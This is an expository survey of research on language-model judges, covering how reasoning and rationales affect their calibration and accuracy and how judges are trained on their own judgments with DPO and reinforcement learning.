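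Training with rationales raised Gemma's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.111 and lowered Qwen's from 0.134 to 0.110. Agreement with the majority label fell by about one point for both models.

The reasoning may not have helped more because Gemini wrote it to justify a vote share it had already seen. A judge trained on such texts has to write the reasons first and derive the number from them, and reasons written to defend 0.7 won't necessarily lead the judge to 0.7.

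On PandaLM, a separate set of 1,000 pairs each labelled by three people, both judges agreed with the human majority more often after training with reasoning. Gemma's agreement was 72.5 percent instead of 68.6, and Qwen's was 71.9 instead of 70.3. The researchers give no ECE for these pairs, so it is unclear whether the judges' calibration also improved.

For reinforcement learning, they spread the same number of votes over 50,000 prompts, one vote each. They gave the judge the Brier reward, $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the judge stated and $y$ is the vote. The training algorithm samples several outputs for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

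Suppose one output ends in 0.9 and another in 0.6. If the vote went to B, their rewards are 0.99 and 0.84, and the bolder output gains. If it went to A, the rewards are 0.19 and 0.64, and the cautious output gains by much more. When B wins 70 percent of the votes on pairs like this one, the average rewards are

$$0.7\times 0.99+0.3\times 0.19=0.75$$
$$0.7\times 0.84+0.3\times 0.64=0.78$$

so over many such pairs the judge moves away from 0.9 and towards 0.7.

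Temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than this reward for Gemma, but its ECE was much higher for Qwen (0.153 against 0.102). After training, Gemma's ECE was 0.088, no better than the 0.087 it had before training when it reasoned first. Training mainly made Gemma better at telling the two responses apart. Compared with reasoning alone, its Brier score fell from 0.145 to 0.095 and its agreement rose from 78.9 to 87.1 percent.

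Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the actual vote. In theory it leads to the same honest answer, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A judge that states 0.99 for B when the vote goes to A gets 0.02 under the Brier reward and −4.6 under the logarithmic one. At 0.999, the rewards are 0.002 and −6.9. Calibration was worse with the logarithmic reward for both judges (0.114 and 0.147), and the researchers suspect that the heavy penalties made training unstable. They report only one version of each reinforcement-trained judge, so their results don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the reward.

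### Fine-tuning on a teacher's rationales

Training a model on rationales can also affect its calibration. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, including arithmetic word problems, sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. They trained one version on only the correct answers and another on rationales followed by the answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer.

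None of these were judging tasks, since the model answered the questions itself. Its confidence was the vote share over ten sampled answers.

Compared with training on answers alone, training with rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but improved ECE on 12. At least five tasks must therefore have combined worse accuracy with better calibration. Across tasks the two changes were still closely related, with a correlation of 0.97. The fitted line is

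$$\text{fall in ECE}=0.75\times\text{rise in accuracy}+0.046$$

On this line, ECE does not change when accuracy drops by 0.061, so rationales could lower a model's accuracy by up to six points and still leave it better calibrated.

However, the correlation partly follows from how ECE is calculated. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Each point of accuracy it gains then lowers its ECE by a point if its average confidence stays the same. The correlation of 0.97 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that rationales help a model recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

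On the five tasks where rationales reduced ECE most, nearly all of them arithmetic, average ECE was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. A model that has to solve a word problem in one step apparently tends to repeat the same wrong number, so its vote share is high while its accuracy is low. Before any fine-tuning, average ECE on these tasks was only 0.122 without a rationale and 0.105 with one, so the rationales mostly prevented the increase in ECE that training on answers alone causes.

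Zhu and colleagues attribute both effects to difficulty. Rationales helped more on tasks where the model trained on answers alone did badly, and where an untrained LLaMA wrote longer rationales. The length of GPT-3.5's rationales was not clearly related to the gains. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other models, rationales still made results worse on some tasks, and the gains in accuracy and ECE were still linearly related, though with different slopes.

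### Longer reasoning

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, conclude that a longer rationale makes calibration worse. They took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists mark their confidence in each finding. They removed the marks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess whether each had been low, medium, high or very high, with reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

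Accuracy rose from 41.7 percent without reasoning to 45.0 percent with 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7 percent at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7 percent at the maximum. On average, the guesses were 6 percent too high without reasoning and 21.3 percent too high at 384 tokens. On a list of possible causes of cancer, graded by the strength of the evidence, the guesses went from 15.6 to 35.6 percent too high, and accuracy fell from 66.9 to 62.4 percent as soon as Gemini reasoned at all.

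The study measured how well Gemini's scores agreed with scientists' confidence in each statement. It did not measure how sure Gemini was of its own guesses, so despite the paper's title, this isn't confidence calibration in the usual sense. Gemini was in effect a pointwise judge with a four-point scale, and longer reasoning made its scores less accurate and too generous. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure near 42 percent has a margin of error of more than five points either way, so the early gain may be chance, but the later fall of nine points is harder to dismiss.

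The paper's other main result is that accuracy rises to 88.3 percent when Gemini can search the web. But the panel's reports are online and print the confidence mark directly after each statement, so the searches may have returned the answers.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence in their own answers. They compared six reasoning models, trained to write long reasoning texts, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Both kinds reasoned about each question and then chose one of ten confidence levels. The researchers scored the answers against known answers to 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two on general knowledge and four on harder academic material.

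The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, sometimes despite lower accuracy. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its chat counterpart, GLM-4, but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246). The printed results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to the last digit on all six sets, which is probably a copying mistake. If so, the count of 33 is based on only five models.

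The chat models reasoned too, so these comparisons don't show what happens without a rationale, but a further experiment does. The researchers had GPT-4.1 cut every detour, such as rejected alternatives and second thoughts, from the reasoning texts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, leaving only the direct path to the answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then gave its answer and confidence after the full text, the shortened text, or no reasoning at all.

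| Reasoning before the answer | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| Direct path only | 73.1% | 0.161 | 50.0% | 0.341 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |

The direct path was enough for accuracy, but ECE was about the same as with no reasoning. The detours were what improved ECE. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, was somewhat better with the direct path than with no reasoning. This matters for judges because a typical rationale, a few sentences supporting one verdict, is much more like the direct path than the full text.

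Other results from Yoon and colleagues are consistent with this. The reasoning models' calibration gradually improved as they wrote. The chat models' calibration showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA it was best before they had written anything. When the chat models saw three examples of reasoning with detours, their calibration improved on both knowledge sets. For GLM-4, ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126. But forcing a reasoning model to continue, by adding "Wait" to the end of its text, did not reliably improve its calibration. Extra length alone doesn't seem to help, so these findings differ less from those of Lacombe and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest.

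Newer studies give mixed results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person of a given age and sex would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official US life tables supplied the true probabilities. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 and the six chat models 0.150, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. Reasoning may not be the cause of the difference, because the groups contain different models and several of the chat models were small.

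Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, varied the reasoning effort of individual models. They asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate population statistics and give ranges that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The ranges contained it 9 to 44 percent of the time. With more reasoning effort, the models gave wider ranges relative to their estimates, but across all models the ranges didn't contain the true value significantly more often.

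In some tests, calibration worsened with reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that on problems with built-in traps, a larger reasoning budget can make small models more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving a problem. Confidence stated afterward was often better calibrated, but on logic problems Claude's ECE worsened from 0.341 to 0.472, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

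### Task, difficulty or measure

Question difficulty explains some of this. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, when a guess had to be within one year, models stated 34.2 percent confidence on average, and the true probability was 9.6 percent. When the margin was 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent, and the true probability was 92.0 percent. Their confidence rose with the wider margin, but by too little, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A rationale that only raises confidence would therefore improve calibration on easy questions and worsen it on hard ones, so whether rationales appear to help can depend on how hard the test set is.

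But difficulty can't account for everything, because the reasoning models tested by Yoon and colleagues kept most of their advantage on the hard academic questions. The type of task doesn't fully explain the results either. Working through the steps should help most in mathematics and logic. It did help in the arithmetic tasks of Zhu and colleagues, but Claude's calibration got worse specifically on logic problems, where a model that has written out a flawed proof has more reason to be confident in its answer than one that has only guessed.

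The way researchers read a model's confidence makes a larger difference. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared several ways of reading it on the same questions, using models that answer questions about images. They measured how well each one ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. Reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 63.6 to 70.4 percent.

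| Source of confidence | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.432 | 0.219 |
| Model's own check of whether its answer is correct | 0.473 | 0.557 |
| Vote share over ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 |

With the same model and questions, reasoning made token probability half as useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and vote share twice as useful. Welch and colleagues explain that the reasoning text usually settles on an answer before the model gives it. The answer is then easy to predict from the text, so its token probability is high whether it is right or wrong. Vote share avoids this because the model reasons from scratch for each sample, so if it could argue for more than one answer, it will sometimes reach different ones.

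A test of the explanation used 3,900 questions from OK-VQA, a set of open questions about pictures. Blanking out every mention of the final answer in each reasoning text, then measuring the answer's token probability again, raised the ranking score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model achieved without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. So most of the harm came from the model having already written its answer down. A judge whose rationale ends with "B is clearly better" has the same problem, which makes the token probability of its verdict a poor guide to whether the verdict is right.

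However, reasoning can make vote share worse at ranking. When the task was to name the breed of a cat or dog, vote share's ranking score fell from 0.525 to 0.264 with reasoning, and accuracy fell slightly. The ranking score doesn't measure calibration.

It also matters when a model states its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that before reasoning, a model can only estimate whether it is likely to solve the problem, while afterwards it can estimate whether its answer is correct. These are different quantities, so a change from one to the other, such as Claude's on logic problems, isn't purely an effect of reasoning on the same estimate. This problem doesn't arise for Li and colleagues' judges, which estimated the probability that B was better both with and without reasoning.

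How confidence is measured explains much of the disagreement among these results. With reasoning, stated confidence is often better calibrated, especially if the reasoning considers alternatives, while token probabilities tend to become less well calibrated. Exceptions such as Claude's result show that the task also matters and that reasoning doesn't always improve the calibration of stated confidence.

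### Accuracy of judges that think

Research on reasoning in judges has mostly measured accuracy. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran three small Qwen3 models as pairwise judges on RewardBench with thinking switched on and off, showing every pair in both orders. They also tried ways of helping the judge without thinking, such as adding a rubric, meaning a written list of criteria. These are the accuracies of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters:

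| Condition | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| No thinking, with rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Thinking brought gains of almost 19 points on hard chat questions and on reasoning tasks, but used about two to two and a half times the computation. On safety, the rubric worked much better, probably because deciding whether a refusal was proper means applying a policy that the judge can't deduce by thinking harder. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern across tasks with their Qwen3 judges.

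The 0.6-billion-parameter judge was too small for thinking to raise its accuracy above 50 percent on hard chat and safety, so it did worse than chance. Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. When the order of the responses was swapped, it kept its verdict in 91.3 percent of cases with thinking and 83.4 percent without.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges without the explanation they normally wrote before judging. On easy comparisons, most judges became less consistent. On hard ones, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved slightly.

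Neither study measured confidence, so the gains in accuracy and consistency leave open whether calibration improved as well.

### Reasoning written by the model under judgment

In the results so far, the judge or answering model reasoned for itself. A judge can also read the reasoning of the model whose answer it is checking, which has quite different effects. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave ten judges a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning that produced the answer. The judges gave a verdict of correct or incorrect without writing a rationale of their own.

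The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23.2 percent were correct. The paper reports errors as shares of all answers; the table shows them recalculated separately as shares of the wrong answers and of the correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Correct answers rejected: answer alone | Correct answers rejected: with reasoning |
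|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge was persuaded by almost everything. Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as more selective, and Claude's overall agreement with the labels rose from 75.8 to 84.0 percent. But the recalculated figures show that Claude also rejected nearly half of the correct answers. Its agreement rose largely because most answers in this set were wrong. With the same error rates and an even mix of right and wrong answers, its agreement would have fallen from 81 to 74 percent. DeepSeek's would still have risen slightly, so the reasoning did more than make it reject answers more often.

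High agreement on easy questions can hide a tendency to accept too many answers. On grade-school mathematics, where 94 percent of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2 to 94.6 percent when it saw the reasoning, because it accepted 99 percent of the answers.

The style of the reasoning strongly influenced whether judges accepted an answer. When the researchers put four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning, the share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6 to 18.4 percent. Putting the facts at the end had a much smaller effect. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, strong or weak, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

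In these results, "overconfidence" means accepting wrong answers. The researchers did not ask the judges how sure they were. The results also don't show that a judge's own rationale misleads it. A model's reasoning for its answer nearly always supports that answer, whereas a judge that writes its own rationale can still accept or reject the answer.

In one of the experiments, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4 percent of its answers when it judged each one immediately after producing it, with its reasoning still in view. As a separate judge, it accepted 61.7 percent with the reasoning and 53.7 percent without. Seeing an argument for the answer was enough to make the model more lenient, whether or not it had just written that argument. This suggests that if a judge's rationale commits to a verdict early, the rest of the rationale may also make the judge more inclined to accept that verdict.

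### What the measurements support for judges

The evidence that rationales improve confidence calibration in judges themselves is limited to two small models and simulated voters. Results from question answering make an improvement plausible when the judge weighs the case for both responses and then states its confidence. They give little reason to expect an improvement from a short rationale that argues for one verdict, and they are evidence against using a verdict's token probability as a measure of confidence when the rationale has already stated that verdict.

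The evidence on accuracy is broader than the evidence on calibration, and it shows that reasoning helps LLM judges most on tasks with steps to check. A team that adds rationales to improve accuracy needs to recheck its confidence thresholds against labels from the people whose judgments it wants to predict.

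## Training a judge on its own rationales

Developers can train a judge on examples of good judgments to make it more accurate, but rationales from human experts are slow and expensive to collect. Several methods therefore have the judge write the examples itself. It judges the same text several times, and the developers select the better judgments by some standard. Training then makes similar judgments more likely, so the result depends heavily on that standard.

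### One round of Self-Rationalization

In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) began with supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two existing data sets, one of scored responses and one of compared pairs, both with rationales. The fine-tuned judge then wrote ten judgments for each of 5,000 inputs from the same data, always with the rationale before the score. The researchers paired better judgments with worse ones, trained the judge on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the new judge on 500 inputs.

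In an invented example of one round, a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, and a response attributes this to the cold air. The cause is low air pressure, which makes water boil at a lower temperature, so the response has a reference score of 2 out of 5. In six of its ten judgments, the judge accepts the explanation and gives a 4. In three, it points out the mistake and gives a 2. In the last, it criticizes the answer only for being short and gives a 3.

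In the best-performing version of the method, the chosen judgment must match the reference score, and the rejected one must differ from it by at least two points. One pair might set "The response confuses cold air with low pressure. Score: 2" against "The explanation is clear and correct. Score: 4." The judgment with a score of 3 goes unused because it is only one point off.

Let $x$ be the input, $j^+$ the chosen judgment and $j^-$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the judge in training, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of the round. The DPO loss for the pair is

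$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(j^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(j^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(j^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(j^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far the judge moves away from the copy. At first the judge and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.69$. Say that training makes the chosen judgment 1,000 times more likely than it was and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to 0.22. Factors of this size are normal for whole texts, because raising the probability of each of 100 tokens by about 7 percent is enough to produce one.

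DPO trains on the rationale as well as the score, so it makes both the remark about air pressure and the 2 more likely. The judge should then identify such mistakes more often on similar questions. In the next round it writes new judgments, and the rejected ones show the errors it still makes in judging.

### Results after two rounds

| Judge | RewardBench total | BiGGen Bench, correlation with human scores | BiGGen Bench, correlation with GPT-4's scores |
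|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| After round 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| After round 2 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Self-Rationalization clearly improved the judge's score on RewardBench but only slightly improved its correlation with human scores. Most of the gain in correlation came earlier, from supervised fine-tuning. The final judge did about as well on both tests as Prometheus-2 8x7B, a much larger specialised judge (0.74 and 0.52).

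The second round raised the RewardBench score from 0.75 to 0.76, a gain that could easily be chance. In a separate run, the researchers did a single round of DPO with 8,000 samples and scored 0.73, two points less than the first round scored with 5,000. Similar runs can therefore differ by more than the second round's gain.

The gains were also uneven across RewardBench. Accuracy was nine points higher than the fine-tuned judge's on both ordinary chat and reasoning tasks. On hard chat questions it was 0.56, compared with 0.53 for the fine-tuned judge and 0.56 for Llama before any training.

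Three annotators compared the judges' rationales and preferred the final judge's to the fine-tuned judge's in 55 percent of cases. The 62 percent win rate in the paper's abstract is the average of this figure and a 69 percent win rate against another model, which the researchers had fine-tuned further on its own best judgments.

### Who decides which judgment is better

The most informative experiment changed only the way the researchers chose the pairs.

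| Choice of pairs | RewardBench total | BiGGen Bench, correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score, at least 2 points apart | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Reference score, at least 1 point apart | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Majority vote, at least 2 points apart | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Judge's ratings of its own judgments, at least 2 points apart | 0.71 | 0.51 |

On RewardBench, reference scores gave the best result, but the judge also beat the fine-tuned model's 0.68 when it supplied its own labels. Another variant, which the paper calls self-assessment, stayed at 0.68. On BiGGen Bench, the source of the labels hardly mattered, but the gap between the two scores in a pair did. With reference scores and a gap of only one point, the judge correlated less well with human scores than the fine-tuned judge did. A judgment that is one point off may be nearly as good as one that matches the reference, so such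 pairs probably teach the judge distinctions that people wouldn't make.

In the pasta example, six of ten judgments gave a 4, so majority voting would make those the chosen judgments, and training would strengthen a mistake the judge already makes most of the time. Trivedi and colleagues likewise attribute the weaker result from majority voting to majority scores that disagree with the reference.

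For the self-rating version, they asked the judge to rate each of its own judgments from 1 to 5, based on the accuracy of the score and the quality of the rationale. The fine-tuned judge couldn't do this reliably and favoured judgments that gave the response a higher score. In the example, it would tend to rate "clear and correct, 4" above "confuses cold air with low pressure, 2", regardless of which was right, and DPO on such pairs would make it more lenient. This may be because fine-tuning had trained it only to rate responses, so praise for the response may have carried over into its rating of the judgment.

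### What the gains do and don't come from

Trivedi and colleagues write that rationales help a judge calibrate its judgments, but their main results measure only score agreement. The DPO loss gives little reason to expect better confidence calibration, because for any one pair it keeps falling as the gap between the two judgments widens. Training therefore rewards the judge for becoming more certain even when it is already very certain, whereas the Brier reward discourages overconfidence.

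The paper also tests how much the rationales matter, by having judges give a score with or without one.

| Judge | RewardBench, with rationale | RewardBench, score only | BiGGen Bench (human), with rationale | BiGGen Bench (human), score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on scores alone | – | 0.72 | – | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned with rationales | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

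Fine-tuning with rationales gave a lower RewardBench score (0.69, reported as 0.68 in the paper's main results) than fine-tuning on scores alone (0.72). The researchers think that long rationales dilute the training signal, since the score is only one token among perhaps a hundred. A team that wants the highest RewardBench accuracy should therefore compare Self-Rationalization's final 0.76 with 0.72, a gain of four points. The other three or four points of improvement only recovered what fine-tuning with rationales had lost.

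The table includes no judge trained with DPO on scores alone, so it can't separate the benefit of rationales from the benefit of showing the judge wrong scores next to right ones.

The text also contradicts the table. According to the text, when neither judge writes a rationale, the final judge does significantly worse than the fine-tuned one. In the table, it does better on RewardBench (0.74 against 0.69) and equally well on BiGGen Bench. If the table is right, five of the seven points gained on RewardBench remain when the judge writes no rationale, which means much of the training's effect must have been directly on its choices. On BiGGen Bench, the gain disappears without the rationale, which fits the paper's theory that better reasons lead to better scores.

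The name "Self-Rationalization" also suggests that the judge was more independent than it was. The reference scores come from Feedback-Collection and Preference-Collection, the data sets used to train the Prometheus judges. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, describe the Prometheus 2 training data as generated by prompting GPT-4. So although the judge wrote its own rationales, it almost certainly learned from GPT-4 which ones to prefer. This would also explain why its correlation with GPT-4's scores, already higher than its correlation with human scores, rose more over the two rounds (by 0.05 compared with 0.03).

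### Human preferences as the standard

Ye and colleagues relied on human labels instead. Their method, Con-J, starts from the chat model Qwen2-7B-Instruct, without first fine-tuning it on rationales from other sources. The model judges each pair of answers eight times. Judgments that agree with the human preference become chosen outputs, and those with the wrong verdict or no verdict become rejected outputs.

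Often all eight judgments agree, so there are no opposing verdicts to pair. The researchers therefore also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and had it write a judgment to fit each hint. This always produces a pair, but the model writes both rationales to defend a verdict it was given.

They trained with DPO plus a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen judgments, to keep DPO from over-optimizing. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two judgments change relative to each other. In the pasta example, the loss would also be 0.22 if the chosen judgment became ten times less likely and the rejected one ten million times less likely. The fine-tuning counters this by directly raising the probability of the chosen judgment.

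Human annotators labelled about 220,000 pairs in three domains for training and testing. Accuracy on the test pairs was as follows:

| Model | Text creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B before training | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Fine-tuned on correct judgments only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| DPO without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Reward model without rationales | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |

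Fine-tuning the model on its own correct judgments barely helped. Ye and colleagues explain that "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" and the same judgment with the answers swapped can each be correct for different pairs. A model that only imitates correct judgments can learn their shared phrasing without learning when each applies. In DPO, phrasing common to the chosen and rejected judgments largely cancels out, so training concentrates on where they differ. Trivedi and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning their judge further on the best of its own ten judgments did not improve its RewardBench total, which was 0.67.

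The last row of the table shows how much the human labels contributed. It gives results for a conventional reward model trained on the same labels but without rationales. This model did about as well as Con-J in math and code, and only the three-point difference in text creation was statistically significant. On ordinary test pairs, a version of Con-J that gave no rationale also did about as well as the full version.

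Rationales helped more when the training data was misleading. In one experiment, the researchers made the preferred answer wordier in every training pair, so a judge could succeed by always choosing the longer one. On test pairs where the shorter answer was better, Con-J was right 58.7 percent of the time with rationales, compared with 47.1 percent without. But as its accuracy improved, its rationales fitted its verdicts less well, probably because the labels covered only the verdicts.

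### Pairs with a known winner

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) avoids preference labels by constructing pairs in which one response should be worse. A model answers a user's request, then writes a similar request with a different meaning and answers that too. If a user wants a packing list for a week of hiking in Norway, the second request might be for a week of skiing there. The skiing list may be just as well written, but it is a poor answer to the hiker's request.

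Using the changed request led to a RewardBench score of 83.8 after one round, compared with 80.7 when the model was asked for a bad answer. An answer that is bad on purpose may be too easy to spot.

The researchers made such pairs for 20,582 real user requests that called for reasoning. In each round, a model judged every pair up to 15 times, and they kept one judgment with the correct verdict, if there was one. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on only the kept judgments, starting from the original model each round.

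RewardBench accuracy rose from 75.4 to 88.3 percent in five rounds, with the largest gain on hard chat questions, from 58.9 to 84.2 percent. Accuracy on the HelpSteer2 validation pairs rose from 65.5 to 71.0 percent, while agreement with human choices on MT-Bench barely changed, from 77.8 to 78.9 percent. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2 reached 87.0 percent on RewardBench in four rounds, so the constructed pairs were at least as useful for that test.

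Two thirds of the RewardBench gain came in the first round, which raised accuracy to 83.9 percent. But in that round, a different model, Mixtral 8x22B, wrote both the responses and the judgments. Llama wrote its own training judgments only from the second round on, and these later rounds added 4.4 points. That is still far more than the other two studies gained from fine-tuning on correct judgments. Llama's much larger size and its earlier training on Mixtral's judgments may have helped.

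The three methods differ in what the judge supplies:

| Method | Writer of the training judgments | Standard for a good judgment | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rationalization | the judge, after fine-tuning on outside rationales | reference scores, probably from GPT-4 | DPO |
| Con-J | the judge, sometimes with a hint | human preferences | DPO with some fine-tuning |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Mixtral in round 1, then the judge | the way the pair was made | fine-tuning on correct judgments |

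All of these methods check the judge's verdicts against labels that come from outside the judge, even Self-Taught Evaluators, which needs no human preferences. Its labels can be wrong, because the answer labeled worse was written for a slightly different request and sometimes suits the original request just as well.

### From fixed pairs to reinforcement learning

These methods apply DPO to a fixed set of judgments that the judge wrote at the start of the round. As training changes the judge, the rejected judgments may contain mistakes it no longer makes, and they don't include its new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the judge writes new judgments throughout training.

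In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges this way, with the usual reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Their algorithm, GRPO, takes a group of judgments of the same input, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight judgments are correct, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The correct judgments get a weight of +1.29 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.77 and become less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the judge learns nothing from that input.

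The better response was again known in each of the 22,000 training pairs. The researchers created 17,000 pairs with the changed-request method from Self-Taught Evaluators. The other 5,000 were pairs of responses to mathematics problems, in which the worse response had a wrong final answer.

An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same pairs with two rounds of DPO, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the training method. Accuracies are in percent, and a JudgeBench verdict counts only if it is correct with the responses in both orders.

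| Test | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correct answers | 53.0 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter judge. At 70 billion parameters, the advantage was small. The 3.4-point difference on JudgeBench amounts to 12 of 350 pairs, and there was no advantage on RewardBench, even though the researchers had used that test to choose which version of J1 to keep.

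A reward can also target a specific weakness, such as sensitivity to the order of the responses. When J1 8B got a reward only for choosing correctly in both orders, swapping the responses changed its verdict in 28.7 percent of PPE's correct-answer pairs, down from 36.8 percent. A pointwise version scored each response separately from 0 to 10, so the order couldn't matter. It got a reward if the better response scored higher, so training needed no reference scores. The 8-billion-parameter pointwise version ranked 53.8 percent of the pairs correctly, while the best pairwise version of that size was right in both orders for 43.9 percent.

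*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a larger gap between methods for a 4-billion-parameter judge that compared short stories. Its accuracy was 60.0 percent before training. Fine-tuning it on its own correct judgments (STaR) raised this to 60.7 percent. Training it to imitate the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 64.7 percent, and GRPO raised it to 83.2 percent. The labels came from another judge, which agreed with readers' votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs, so the 83.2 percent measures agreement with that judge rather than with readers.

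STaR's gain of 0.7 points is close to what Con-J found without DPO. In both cases, a small judge learned little from its own correct judgments until training also used the wrong ones. However, neither GRPO with this simple reward nor DPO on verdict labels checks the reasoning, so a flawed rationale that reaches the right verdict counts as a success.

### Successors in 2026

Two judges from August 2026 extend the method in opposite ways. One gets higher scores by learning from other models' rationales, and the other is an attempt to remove outside labels from the reward.

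In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a panel of strong models judge pairs of chatbot responses, discuss their disagreements and agree on a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human one, and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to write such discussions on its own. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using separate rewards for a correct verdict, a useful discussion, efficiency and the right format. The verdict reward also depends on whether an error began in the opening assessments or during the discussion.

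JudgePanel scored 74.5 percent on JudgeBench and 91.3 percent on RewardBench, the best results among the judges compared. The 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught Evaluator scored 63.1 and 90.5 percent. The comparison did not include J1, whose 70-billion-parameter version has a higher published score than JudgePanel on RewardBench (93.3 percent) but a lower one on RM-Bench (82.7 against 87.5 percent). JudgePanel is therefore not clearly stronger than J1, though it is much smaller.

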